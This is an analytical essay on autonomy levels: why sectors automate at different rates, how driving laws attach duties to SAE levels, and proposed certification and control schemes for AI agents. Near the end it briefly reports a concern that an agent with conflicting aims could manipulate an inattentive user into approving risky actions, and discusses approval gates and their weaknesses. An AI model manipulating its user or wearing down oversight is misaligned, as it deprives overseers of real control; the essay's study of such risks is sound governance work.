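Control over the surroundings does not fully explain how quickly a sector automates. If it did, tractors, which work slowly in private, nearly empty fields, would have become driverless before both kinds of truck. Satellite-guided steering spread quickly, and the US Department of Agriculture reported in 2023 that farmers used it on more than half of the land planted with the main field crops, but they still sat in the cab. In January 2022, Deere announced its first production tractor that could work without a driver in the cab, initially for tilling soil. Driverless fieldwork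 remains much rarer than automatic steering.

Sectors automate at different speeds partly because driving is only part of the job. A farmer planting maize also has to notice a blocked seed tube or a planter set too shallow. Tilling was automated before planting partly because mistakes in tilling matter less. The damage from bad planting may not appear until weeks later, when it is too late to replant.

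### Surgical robots and eye scans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first surgical robot in 1993. Three decades later, most cleared surgical robots still did nothing by themselves. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, screened 37,981 records from the FDA's databases, found 49 robots and gave each an autonomy level from 1 to 5.

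| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists while the surgeon controls it continuously | 42 |
| 2 | Carries out preset actions for one task | 4 |
| 3 | Draws up a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon reviews | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Works with high or full autonomy | 0 |

The regulator had cleared two of the three Level 3 robots by 2011, one for prostate biopsies and one for hair transplants. The third, from Think Surgical, mills bone for knee and hip implants and dates from 2015. In 2023 the company released a Level 2 device, a handheld tool that corrects for movements of the surgeon's hand. Like the German carmakers, Think Surgical added a lower-level product after selling a higher-level one.

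*Surgery 4.0*, a paper from August 2026, instead puts robotic bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser reshapes the cornea by itself. The disagreement about milling is mostly about definitions. In the six-level medical scheme that Eliot reproduces, a Level 3 robot needs the doctor to choose or approve its plan, while a Level 4 robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision. The surgeon approves the milling plan, so Lee and colleagues' Level 3 rating seems right. The lasers are a fairer objection, because Lee and colleagues searched only the regulator's routes for lower-risk devices. Lasers that reshape corneas went through the route for high-risk devices, so the review would have missed them whatever their level of autonomy.

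Reading eye scans is also a medical task under the same regulator, but it went straight to being done without a doctor. Diabetes can damage the retina, so people with the disease need regular eye checks. In April 2018 the drug regulator authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina and decides whether the patient should see a specialist, without a clinician interpreting the images. In its trial of 900 people, the system detected about 87% of those with more than mild retinal disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

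Authorisation did not lead to wide use. For a 2023 study in NEJM AI, Kevin Wu and colleagues searched a large set of US insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for this type of scan by June of that year, although more than 30 million Americans have diabetes.

### What separates the six cases

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and conditions vary from site to site.

| Case | Control over the surroundings | Loss from a failure | Cost of checking the work | Labour saved per machine | Who must approve |
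|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro train | Very high | Very high, but the train can usually stop | Low, from a control room | A driver for every hour of service | Rail safety authority and city |
| Mine haul truck | High | Mostly damage and lost production | Low, from a control room | Several drivers, because it runs day and night | Mine owner and mine inspectorate |
| Freight truck | Low | Very high | Moderate | One or two drivers | Road authorities, insurer and truck maker |
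| Tractor | Fairly high | Usually low, but a lost crop is costly | High for planting, low for tilling | A few hundred hours a year | Farmer, and workplace regulators in some places |
| Surgical robot | Low, because bodies differ | Very high and often permanent | A surgeon watches throughout | None while the surgeon must attend | Drug regulator, hospital and surgeon |
| Eye-scan reader | High, with one camera and one disease | Moderate, since a later scan may catch a miss | High, because checking means reading the scan again | Minutes of a specialist's time | Drug regulator, insurer and clinic |

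No single column puts the cases in the order in which they spread. Metros have the most controlled surroundings, but took over forty years to reach 11%. Farms are easier to control than motorways, yet developers have put a great deal of money into trucks. The conditions have to be combined, and simply adding them up is enough to show why two machines at the same autonomy level can have opposite prospects.

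### The gain from an hour of unattended running

Let *L* be the labour saved in an hour of running without a person, *R* the cost of remote staff for that hour, *p* the number of costly failures per hour beyond those a human operator would have had, *D* the average loss from such a failure, and *E* the cost of the extra equipment, spread over the hours it runs. The gain per hour, *G*, is then:

*G* = *L* − *R* − *pD* − *E*

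If *G* is below zero, the owner is better off with a person on board, however well the machine drives. The example below uses illustrative numbers to compare a haul truck with a tractor, both at Level 4.

| Per hour of running | Haul truck | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Labour saved (*L*) | $60 | $25 |
| Remote staff (*R*) | $3.50 | $5 |
| Extra failures (*pD*) | $5, from one $50,000 failure in 10,000 hours | $2.50, from one $5,000 failure in 2,000 hours |
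| Extra equipment (*E*) | $30, from $900,000 over 30,000 hours | $40, from $60,000 over 1,500 hours |
| Gain (*G*) | $21.50 | −$22.50 |

The truck's equipment costs fifteen times as much as the tractor's but costs less per hour of use. A mine runs its trucks for perhaps 6,000 hours a year, whereas this farmer needs the tractor for 300, mostly in spring and autumn. The tractor would break even at about 690 hours a year. A contractor who works for several farms might reach that, so contractors are more likely than small farmers to buy early. Better software would hardly help this farmer, because even a tractor that never failed and needed no remote staff would lose $15 an hour.

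Remote staffing matters less than its prominence in company announcements suggests. The truck's $3.50 an hour assumes one supervisor, at $70 an hour, for 20 trucks. Moving to CiDi's reported ratio of one to 100 would save another $2.80 an hour per truck. Most of the saving comes from the first few trucks a supervisor takes on.

For a freight truck, the failure term matters most. Suppose automation saves $35 an hour in labour but adds $2 for remote staff and $10 for equipment, leaving $23. A fleet of 100 trucks, each running 4,350 hours a year, would gain about $10 million a year. One extra crash a year with $10 million in damages would cancel that gain. A freight operator therefore needs good evidence about events too rare to appear in a short trial, whereas a haul truck's owner can tolerate an occasional dented truck. The same calculation also fits airlines' reluctance to give up a second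 pilot, whose pay is small compared with the loss of an aircraft.

Surgical robots fail at the first step. The surgeon who supervises a bone-milling robot stands watching the monitor and the cutting tool, so *R* is at least as large as *L*. Hospitals buy these robots for other reasons, such as more accurate cuts.

### What the sum leaves out

The sum counts labour savings as the only benefit, which is badly wrong for metros. After Paris automated Line 4, its peak service rose from 91% to 102% of the planned level, according to RATP Dev. When the pandemic left the network short of staff, Paris cut off-peak service on other lines by up to half but kept its two driverless lines running normally. A city may reasonably pay for this reliability even if it saves nothing on wages. RATP Dev sells its services operating such lines, so its examples are likely to be among the most favourable.

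The law can forbid an automated machine even where it would be profitable. California has long required an operator at the controls of a moving tractor, and in 2022 the state's workplace-safety board rejected a request from the tractor maker Monarch to change the rule. A Californian farmer with enough hours of work for a driverless tractor to break even still could not have legally used one.

Labour agreements affect how soon automation saves money. RATP Dev advises cities to offer drivers promotion, a transfer to another line or a path to retirement before conversion starts. A large network like Paris can move drivers to lines that still use them. A city with a single metro line has fewer other jobs to offer, and may keep paying its drivers for years after the trains become driverless.

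Public trust also varies by place. Parisians have readily accepted driverless trains, but Veronica Vanterpool of the engineering firm AECOM told RATP Dev that some Americans feel insecure on a train without staff. An operator that hires attendants to reassure passengers loses part of the labour saving, even though the technology works equally well in both countries.

Finally, the sum depends on whose losses it includes. A company that doesn't have to pay for the harm its machine causes will count a smaller *D* than the public does, so it may remove the person too early. Fear of one enormous lawsuit may instead lead a company to keep the person longer than it should.

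### Will AI make the sectors converge?

Most of these differences arose before AI could do much outside narrow tasks. Some forecasters think much more capable AI will soon eliminate them.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He argues that AI will soon match the best human AI researchers, and will then speed up its own development so much that it becomes expert in everything else.

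The evidence for the first step is strong. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel also cites the evaluation group METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed within a year, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

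Patel quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Laboratories want a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why, and persistent trial and error can find one.

That is a good reply about AI research, but it makes the second step harder. Trial and error works quickly when results are easy to check. A computer can check a proof, and researchers can measure whether a new method trains a better model. But surgeons can test a new lung operation only by performing it, and farmers need a season to test a new way of planting. AI might get around this with better simulations or by learning more from each trial, but progress in mathematics is only weak evidence that it will.

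Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving fast, but they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They don't treat that delay as permanent and want researchers to find out whether testing could become faster.

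Kapoor and colleagues also dispute how capable AI is now. They see a "growing chasm" between how it performs on tasks with checkable results and how it performs on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is direct evidence about the kind of work that Patel's argument depends on, but it could become outdated as quickly as agents' early scores on freelance work did.

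*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes endanger people. It gives the example of hospital software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but it missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. The example supports caution about new systems, but it doesn't isolate the effect of slow institutions, because the software was not good enough.

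The eye-scan reader is a better test of their view than surgical robots, because nobody had a Level 4 surgical robot ready for the regulator to delay. The eye-scan reader had passed its trial and had the regulator's permission to work without a doctor, but five years later few clinics were using it, so something other than a lack of permission or of a working system held it back.

Some organisations automate quickly. Chinese mines nearly quadrupled their driverless trucks in a year. In a mine, one owner pays for the trucks, controls the roads and keeps the savings, so few other people have to agree. By contrast, a clinic that buys an eye-scan reader must fit it into appointments, get insurers to pay and arrange for specialists to see the patients it refers.

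Patel's forecast is about capability and Kapoor and colleagues' main forecast is about adoption, so both could be right. AI could match the best surgeons by 2030 while nearly every operation still has a surgeon in charge. More capable AI should reduce failures and the need for remote staff, and may let cheaper sensors replace expensive ones, but it won't lengthen the planting season or make a motorway crash less deadly.

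Software work has few of these obstacles. An agent needs no new vehicle, can work at any hour and can often test its own code. A programmer can usually undo a bad change. This helps explain why coding made up so much of agents' early use. Bookkeeping and routine legal drafting share some of these features, though a mistake in a signed contract is harder to reverse. By this reasoning, both should be automated well before surgery or planting, even if one model becomes expert at all four at the same time.

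## Laws that attach duties to a driving level

The gain from removing a person also depends on the law, which can add duties and liability at a particular autonomy level. For cars, most of these rules begin at Level 3, where the system takes over watching the road. SAE's committee drew that boundary to classify designs and set no safety requirements on either side of it. When a law adopts the boundary, legal and financial consequences depend on how a carmaker describes its own system.

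### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has required carmakers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact. Level 1 systems are exempt, and the rules for Level 2 systems differ from those for Level 3 and above.

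| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

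Suppose a car under software control clips a parked van. Nobody is hurt, no airbag inflates, and the repair costs $4,000. A robotaxi company has to report the crash. If the same software was running as Level 2 assistance in a customer's car, nobody has to report it, even if the car had to be towed. Comparing reported crash counts for robotaxis and Level 2 cars therefore requires removing the minor crashes first. The penalty for failing to report can reach $27,874 a day.

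The order treats a prototype as a Level 3 to 5 system if the finished version is meant to be one, so a robotaxi developer can't avoid the stricter rules by putting a safety driver at the wheel. But this makes the classification depend on what the company intends. Tesla plans to bring unsupervised driving to its customers' cars, so on a broad reading the supervised version those customers use now is a prototype. Tesla can reply that it is a finished product that needs supervision.

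NHTSA found that under earlier versions of the order, some companies had misreported Level 2 systems as higher-level ones, and some had done the reverse. A company gains nothing by reporting more crashes than it must, so at least some of these errors were probably honest.

The order runs until April 2028. NHTSA has also announced that it plans to propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. In May 2026, the agency's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* requested approval to collect the reports for another three years.

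A higher level can also remove duties. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Transportation proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automation. A company that makes a taxi without pedals would therefore want the higher classification.

### California's permits and Tesla's declaration

California uses the same line to determine whether a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate a vehicle. The permit is required for autonomous vehicles, which the California Code of Regulations defines as those that meet SAE's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5.

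The DMV made the permits more demanding on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets the minimum for each test phase at 50,000 miles (80,000 km) for light vehicles and ten times that for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

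Once its cars are on the road, the company must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of being told to. It must also report system failures, hard braking and stranded vehicles. Police can issue it a notice when a car breaks a traffic rule, and the DMV can limit its fleet size, speeds or operating area. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that robotaxi companies must also meet the state utilities commission's separate requirements, which the new rules don't change.

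None of this applies to a Level 2 car. When the DMV asked Tesla about its city-driving feature, a company lawyer replied that it would "firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability", according to Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current 'Full Self-Driving Beta' Will Always Be a Level 2*. In January 2022 the department said it was reconsidering. Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022) reports that if the DMV had classed the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on a public road, even those under manual control.

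Four years later, Tesla still had lighter legal duties, even when carrying paying passengers. Its California ride service runs on the kind of charter permit a limousine company holds, and the person at the wheel is legally the driver. EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reports that Tesla has no autonomous-vehicle reporting duties there because the system is Level 2. The public can therefore look up Waymo's monthly driverless rides in California, but has no comparable figures for Tesla.

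Uber had made a similar argument in 2016, when it ran self-driving test cars in San Francisco without a permit on the grounds that a person had to monitor them. It stopped when the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. An article from Stanford Law School's internet and society centre (Stanford CIS, 2021) compared the two companies, noting that Uber used its cars to develop the technology, whereas Tesla owners used theirs mainly to get somewhere. The article still argued that California's testing rules covered Tesla's system.

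The 2026 rules give the DMV more power to dispute a manufacturer's classification of its vehicle. The last published draft, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), covers vehicles that can operate at Level 3 or above or are designed to. The department may use any relevant information to classify a vehicle, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) gives manufacturer demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage as examples. A video of a car crossing a city without help could presumably count. But the draft still excludes systems that need constant human monitoring, so Tesla still has a good defence as long as its cars really need that monitoring.

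### Two United Nations regulations

Many countries outside North America, including those of the European Union, approve new car models under United Nations regulations. A maker submits a car, an authority in one country checks it, and the others recognise the approval. Regulation 157 covers systems that let the driver look away on motorways, and Regulation 171 covers assistance that the driver must supervise. People in the industry call them the Level 3 and Level 2 rules, although Regulation 157 doesn't mention SAE levels.

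Regulation 157 applies to one function, automated lane keeping. The system has to do all the driving while it is on, check that the driver is available to take over, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. It must also record when it was in control, so that investigators can tell who was driving. The first version, in force since January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes.

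Under Regulation 171, the driver stays responsible and the system must monitor the driver constantly. The car may steer without the driver's hands on the wheel on motorways and begin a lane change by itself.

S&P Global found that few countries besides Germany have written the expanded Regulation 157 into national law, which a country must do before anyone can use a system approved under it there. But Regulation 171 presents fewer legal obstacles, so a maker with approval under it can sell in many countries at once.

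The carmaker still decides which approval to seek, but it faces official checks even if it chooses the lower one. A car that doesn't warn a driver who is reading e-mail would fail Regulation 171. The United States has no equivalent approval step, because carmakers there certify their own vehicles. S&P Global notes that hands-free driving was never formally prohibited there, so companies could introduce it without waiting for a rule.

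### China's standard and draft law

China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, applies to passenger and freight vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended standard from 2024, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

China's rules will require makers to manage safety from design until after sale, and to test each system in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads before deploying it. Cheng (2026), in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, adds that a Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver is ready and able to take over. The maker must also use the manual, its website and the car's displays to tell users the car's level, where the system works (its operating domain) and what they remain responsible for.

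The standard governs how companies build and test the cars, while a draft amendment to the national traffic law covers responsibility on the road. The legislature's standing committee received the draft for a first reading on 25 August 2026. If a car breaks a traffic rule while its autonomous function is on, the maker or importer would be responsible, and a maker that blames something else would have to prove it. A car in assisted mode would be treated as an ordinary car with a driver. Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) reports that responsibility depends on whether the function was on at the time, so, as with SAE's levels, owning a capable car doesn't by itself change anyone's duties.

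Accounts of the draft differ on how much responsibility it shifts to the maker. Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* describes the maker as responsible for accidents, while Sixth Tone refers to responsibility for traffic violations. The narrower reading is probably correct, because Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone that they do not fully address compensation, product liability or criminal liability.

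An expert told Yicai Global that the draft also does not address a system that switches itself off just before a crash, leaving the driver formally in charge for the last second. The US reporting order avoids this problem with its 30-second window. However, that window only determines who files a report. It would be too crude for deciding who pays, because a driver who took over 25 seconds before a crash may have caused it alone.

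### The gain from declaring Level 2

If duties and liability rise sharply at Level 3, and makers declare their own systems' levels, a maker can gain by building a more capable system and still calling it Level 2. A calculation with invented figures shows when this happens.

Suppose each car drives 10,000 km a year with the system on, and every mistake that nobody catches costs $50,000. At Level 2 the driver catches some mistakes, but watches less carefully as mistakes become rarer. The maker pays 10% of the cost of the mistakes the driver misses, through lawsuits. At Level 3 nobody is watching, and the maker pays the full cost of every mistake.

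| Distance between dangerous mistakes | Share the Level 2 driver catches | Yearly harm per car at Level 2 | Maker's part of it | Maker's cost at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 99% | $500 | $50 | $50,000 |
| 1 million km | 50% | $250 | $25 | $500 |
| 10 million km | 50% | $25 | $2.50 | $50 |

If owners would pay an extra $300 a year to look away from the road, the maker should declare Level 2 for the first two systems and Level 3 for the last. Level 2 is the right choice for everyone with the first system, because it needs a driver. The last system is so reliable that the extra income easily covers the liability. The incentive to declare a lower level therefore weakens once a system becomes very reliable.

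The middle system is the problem because it is good enough that drivers stop watching, but its maker isn't confident enough to pay for its mistakes. Suppose a better driver-monitoring camera would cost $100 a year per car and raise the share of mistakes caught from 50% to 90%. The yearly harm would fall by $200, but the maker would save only $20, so it wouldn't install the camera unless a regulator or its customers insisted. The problem comes more from how little the maker pays for harm at Level 2 than from the label itself.

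The 10% figure may be too low. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash with Autopilot on, and ordered it to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. A maker that expects such verdicts has a stronger reason to keep drivers attentive, whatever level it declares. But these cases are uncertain and slow; this one reached a jury six years after the crash.

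A maker gains most when its system is regulated as Level 2 but marketed as if it were Level 4. Several authorities have responded by regulating names. In December 2025 the California DMV ruled that "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for driver assistance and broke state law (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). The Chinese draft requires makers to define the two kinds of function clearly, after disputes over companies that sold assistance as "intelligent driving". Accurate names should help some buyers, but drivers who know the rules can still get bored, so the names don't change the figures in the table.

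### Koopman's line at the junction

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, wants laws to group some Level 2 features with Level 3. *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (Koopman, 2024) proposes a formal definition for the industry's informal label "Level 2+". A feature would be Level 2+ if it met the definition of Level 2 and could also turn at a junction or take a motorway interchange. A feature that changes lanes but stays on the same road would remain Level 2.

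Koopman argues that people who no longer steer tend to stop paying attention, and that a system that can make turns gives them more to supervise and more reason to relax. At a left turn across traffic, an ordinary driver waits for a gap before pressing the accelerator. A supervising driver has to guess whether the car has seen the oncoming vehicle, and may find out only when the car moves. After 100 correct turns, few people will be ready to brake on the next. Koopman concludes that the car must keep itself safe until the driver is paying attention again, which could take 10 or 30 seconds or longer. This makes the car more like a Level 3 system than a Level 2 one for legal purposes.

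The main advantage of his line is that anyone can check it. An inspector can take the car to a junction and see whether it turns, and the maker can't change the result by rewriting the manual.

However, the line leaves out some of the danger. Koopman cites deaths in cars that only kept their lane and speed, and a supervising driver is most likely to get bored on a long straight motorway. He thinks camera monitoring and limits on where a system will switch on may eventually address the worst of these cases. Makers could also respond by selling features that hand back control before every exit, which would add handovers without making drivers more attentive.

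The effect of the reclassification depends on the law. Under the federal reporting order, Tesla would have to report tow-aways and minor damage in its customers' cars, a modest demand. In California, the cars would fall under a permit system that has companies progress to driverless testing, which a car designed to need a driver could not complete. Lawmakers there would have to write separate duties for supervised cars, such as driver monitoring and crash data.

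In a 2022 post, Koopman argued that no government should write the driving levels into safety rules, and he praised Regulation 157 for leaving them out. At the time, he also thought that any car able to turn at junctions by itself was a prototype that only trained testers should drive. His 2024 proposal asks for less. It would add a definition to the bills that legislators were already drafting around Level 3, which he considered the quickest way to cover cars already on the road.

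In 2021 he had also suggested a liability rule under which a supervising driver would be responsible for safety unless the car did something too dangerous or sudden for a reasonable driver to correct. This rule could do more than reclassification to fix the problem in the middle row of the table, since the maker would pay for the mistakes drivers are least able to catch. Courts would have to decide case by case what a reasonable driver could have done, but they already do this in ordinary negligence cases.

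### Britain's self-driving test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a legal test of whether a vehicle can drive itself, instead of using numbered levels. The Act followed a long review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission.

To pass the British test, a vehicle must be designed to travel autonomously and be able to do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government decides whether a vehicle passes and must judge safety by principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A dangerous system would therefore fail the test even if it is Level 4 under SAE's definitions.

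An authorised feature is then classified by whether it needs someone in the vehicle who can take over. If it does, that person is the "user in charge", who can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while the feature is on, but must respond to a request to take over and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If it doesn't, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the trip. In both cases, a government-approved company is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

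This prevents carmakers from overstating their systems, since they can't authorise their own cars, but it does much less to prevent understatement. A carmaker doesn't have to apply for authorisation, and without it the person at the wheel is an ordinary driver with ordinary liability, however capable the software. The Act tries to limit the resulting confusion by making it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that suggests it can drive itself. A company could still legally sell the middle system in the table as supervised assistance under a modest name.

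The Act received royal assent in May 2024, but most of it still needs detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027, and brought forward a permit scheme for pilot taxi and bus services to spring 2026. On that timetable, no private car can be authorised as self-driving before late 2027, so there is no record yet of how the test works in practice.

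### How far the law explains the shortage of Level 3 cars

If the law were the main reason for the shortage, Level 3 cars should have sold well in places that allowed them.

| Place | Legal position of private Level 3 cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Legal since 2017, with UN approval available from 2021 | Mercedes and BMW sold systems and withdrew them in 2026 |
| Japan | Legal since April 2020 | Honda leased 100 cars |
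| California and Nevada | Both states approved Mercedes' system in 2023 | Mercedes sold it from December 2023 and withdrew it in 2026 |
| China | Conditional approvals since December 2025 | Trials on selected roads |
| Britain | No authorisation possible yet | None |

Britain shows that the law can keep the number of cars using the feature at zero, and Audi's experience before 2020 suggests the same. Legal permission isn't enough for wide use. In Germany, Japan and the two American states, buyers could have the feature, but few wanted it at the price.

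In Germany, Mercedes' system never went above 95 km/h and BMW's never went above 60 km/h, although the UN regulation had allowed 130 km/h since 2023. The legal maximum therefore didn't limit their speed. The makers had either not solved the engineering for higher speeds or not found it worth paying for.

Liability is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it can discourage a maker even where the product is legal. German law somewhat reduces the maker's exposure. A crash victim can claim against the car's registered keeper and the insurer, as after any other crash, though the insurer may then try to recover the money from the maker. Sales in Germany were still poor, but liability may have contributed, because the maker could not be sure how often insurers would succeed. No country has offered Level 3 with the driver liable for everything, so the German result cannot be compared with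 such a case.

The law also affected cost, because a maker that can sell a system in only a few countries has to recover its development costs from fewer buyers. If testing and approval cost €200 million, for example, that is €10,000 each for 20,000 German buyers but €1,000 each for 200,000 buyers across Europe. Supervised systems had the wider market partly because regulators made approval easier. Some of the apparently weak demand for an expensive product therefore results from the law, even in Germany.

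On this evidence, the law explains most of the delay before 2021 and the continuing absence in Britain, but only part of the withdrawals in 2026. China should provide a better test. Volkswagen aims to deliver Level 3 cars there in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*), and the mandatory standard takes effect that July. If the traffic law also passes, makers will have a large market with one technical standard and clearer responsibility, so poor sales would be difficult to blame on the law.

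### The case for keeping a numbered line

The strongest reason to use the level as a threshold is that assigning responsibility requires a sharp boundary. Drivers have to know whether they are allowed to look down at a phone before they do it, and insurers have to know whose mistakes they are covering. Neither can learn this from a description of a car's operating domain or readiness. Both can tell directly from whether the car is Level 2 or Level 3, and engineers and regulators in many countries already use these terms.

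The alternatives also have boundaries that makers can design around. Koopman's boundary is a turn at a junction. Britain's depends on whether someone is monitoring the car in order to intervene "immediately", so officials may have to decide how many seconds that allows. Britain's boundary is close to SAE's line between Levels 2 and 3, but Britain changes who applies the test and requires a car to be safe in order to pass. A country that prefers numbered levels could adopt both changes.

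Lawmakers have attached duties other than responsibility to the line, and the level is a poorer guide to some of them. The need for driver monitoring depends on how easily people lose attention, which is a greater concern at Level 2 than at Level 4. The need for crash data depends more on how many cars use a system and how new the system is than on its level. The level still has a practical use here, because a robotaxi company finds every scrape when it inspects its fleet, while a carmaker may never hear that a customer dented a bumper. But most new cars can now send data to their makers, so a regulator could require reports of any crash the car detects, at Level 2 and above.

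## What rules for AI agents could attach to

A carmaker sets a car's autonomy level when it designs the car, but partway through a job, a user can change how much an AI agent does on its own. A rule that based duties on an agent's level would therefore need someone to determine the level and some way to keep the agent from exceeding it.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, from a user who operates the agent to one who only observes it. They want an outside body to certify agents, which could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit evaluator such as METR, or a company. Each certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may run with a given model, prompts and tools in a given environment.

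To get a certificate of an agent's autonomy level, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or argument. The developer would have to apply again after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment, though small changes could be approved faster.

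The certificate would travel with the agent so that other developers and agents could read it. Feng and colleagues think this would help people who combine agents into teams. In a team of only Level 1 agents, every agent would wait for instructions, while a team of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or audit it.

An autonomy certificate permits a degree of independence, not a particular action. An agent with a Level 3 certificate has to consult its user as it works, but a buyer would have to check its tools to find out whether it can send money.

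Proving that an agent never exceeds an autonomy level is also harder than showing that it can work at that level. Suppose an agent skips a required consultation once in 1,000 tasks. A test of 100 tasks would miss the fault about 90% of the time, and the issuer would need about 3,000 tasks without a fault to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. The test that Feng and colleagues sketch would not help much because it measures capability. An issuer could more easily inspect software that blocks the agent until a person replies than test for rare faults.

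Feng and colleagues recognise that even with a reliable block, an agent whose aims conflict with its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions while staying within its certified level.

### Controls that increase with the level

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) sketches a scheme in which a company's controls increase with an agent's autonomy level. Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, offered it for discussion rather than as a standard.

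| Level | What the agent may do | Main controls | Who approves its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act once a person has approved each action | A gate that holds every action until someone approves it | Business owner |
| 2 | Carry out a plan that a person has approved | Progress monitoring, and checkpoints for undoing work | Manager and security team |
| 3 | Decide for itself within set limits | Software that blocks anything outside the limits, and a way to reach a person | Formal review board |
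| 4 | Run across a broad area while people watch for trouble | Constant monitoring and an off switch | Senior executives, who accept the risk in writing |

At Level 0 the AI can only advise. At Level 5 it could set its own goals, and Reavis considers that level unsuitable for business use today. Reviews would become more frequent at higher levels, from perhaps once a year at Level 1 to once a week at Level 4.

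The scheme sensibly requires anyone who wants to give an agent more freedom to persuade more senior people. But it applies the lightest oversight to Level 1, the arrangement that depends most on a person's attention. The main safeguard against a mistake there is someone clicking "approve", and approval fatigue could go unnoticed for months between yearly reviews.

Reavis took the SAE driving levels as a model, describing them as a vocabulary that regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers all understand. That overstates how well consumers understand them, since many Europeans said in a survey that they could already buy a self-driving car.

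He conceded much of the case against a single number. He wrote that autonomy alone does not determine risk, and suggested a matrix that sets controls by both level and kind of action. He asked whether one system might need Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others, and how an auditor would verify a level at all. His best argument, which does not depend on levels, was that a policy that an agent should change only test systems is meaningless if the agent has access to the live ones and nothing stops it from using that access.

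### Singapore's framework and the EU's AI Act

In Davos on 22 January 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced a government framework for AI agents. The ministry's press release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

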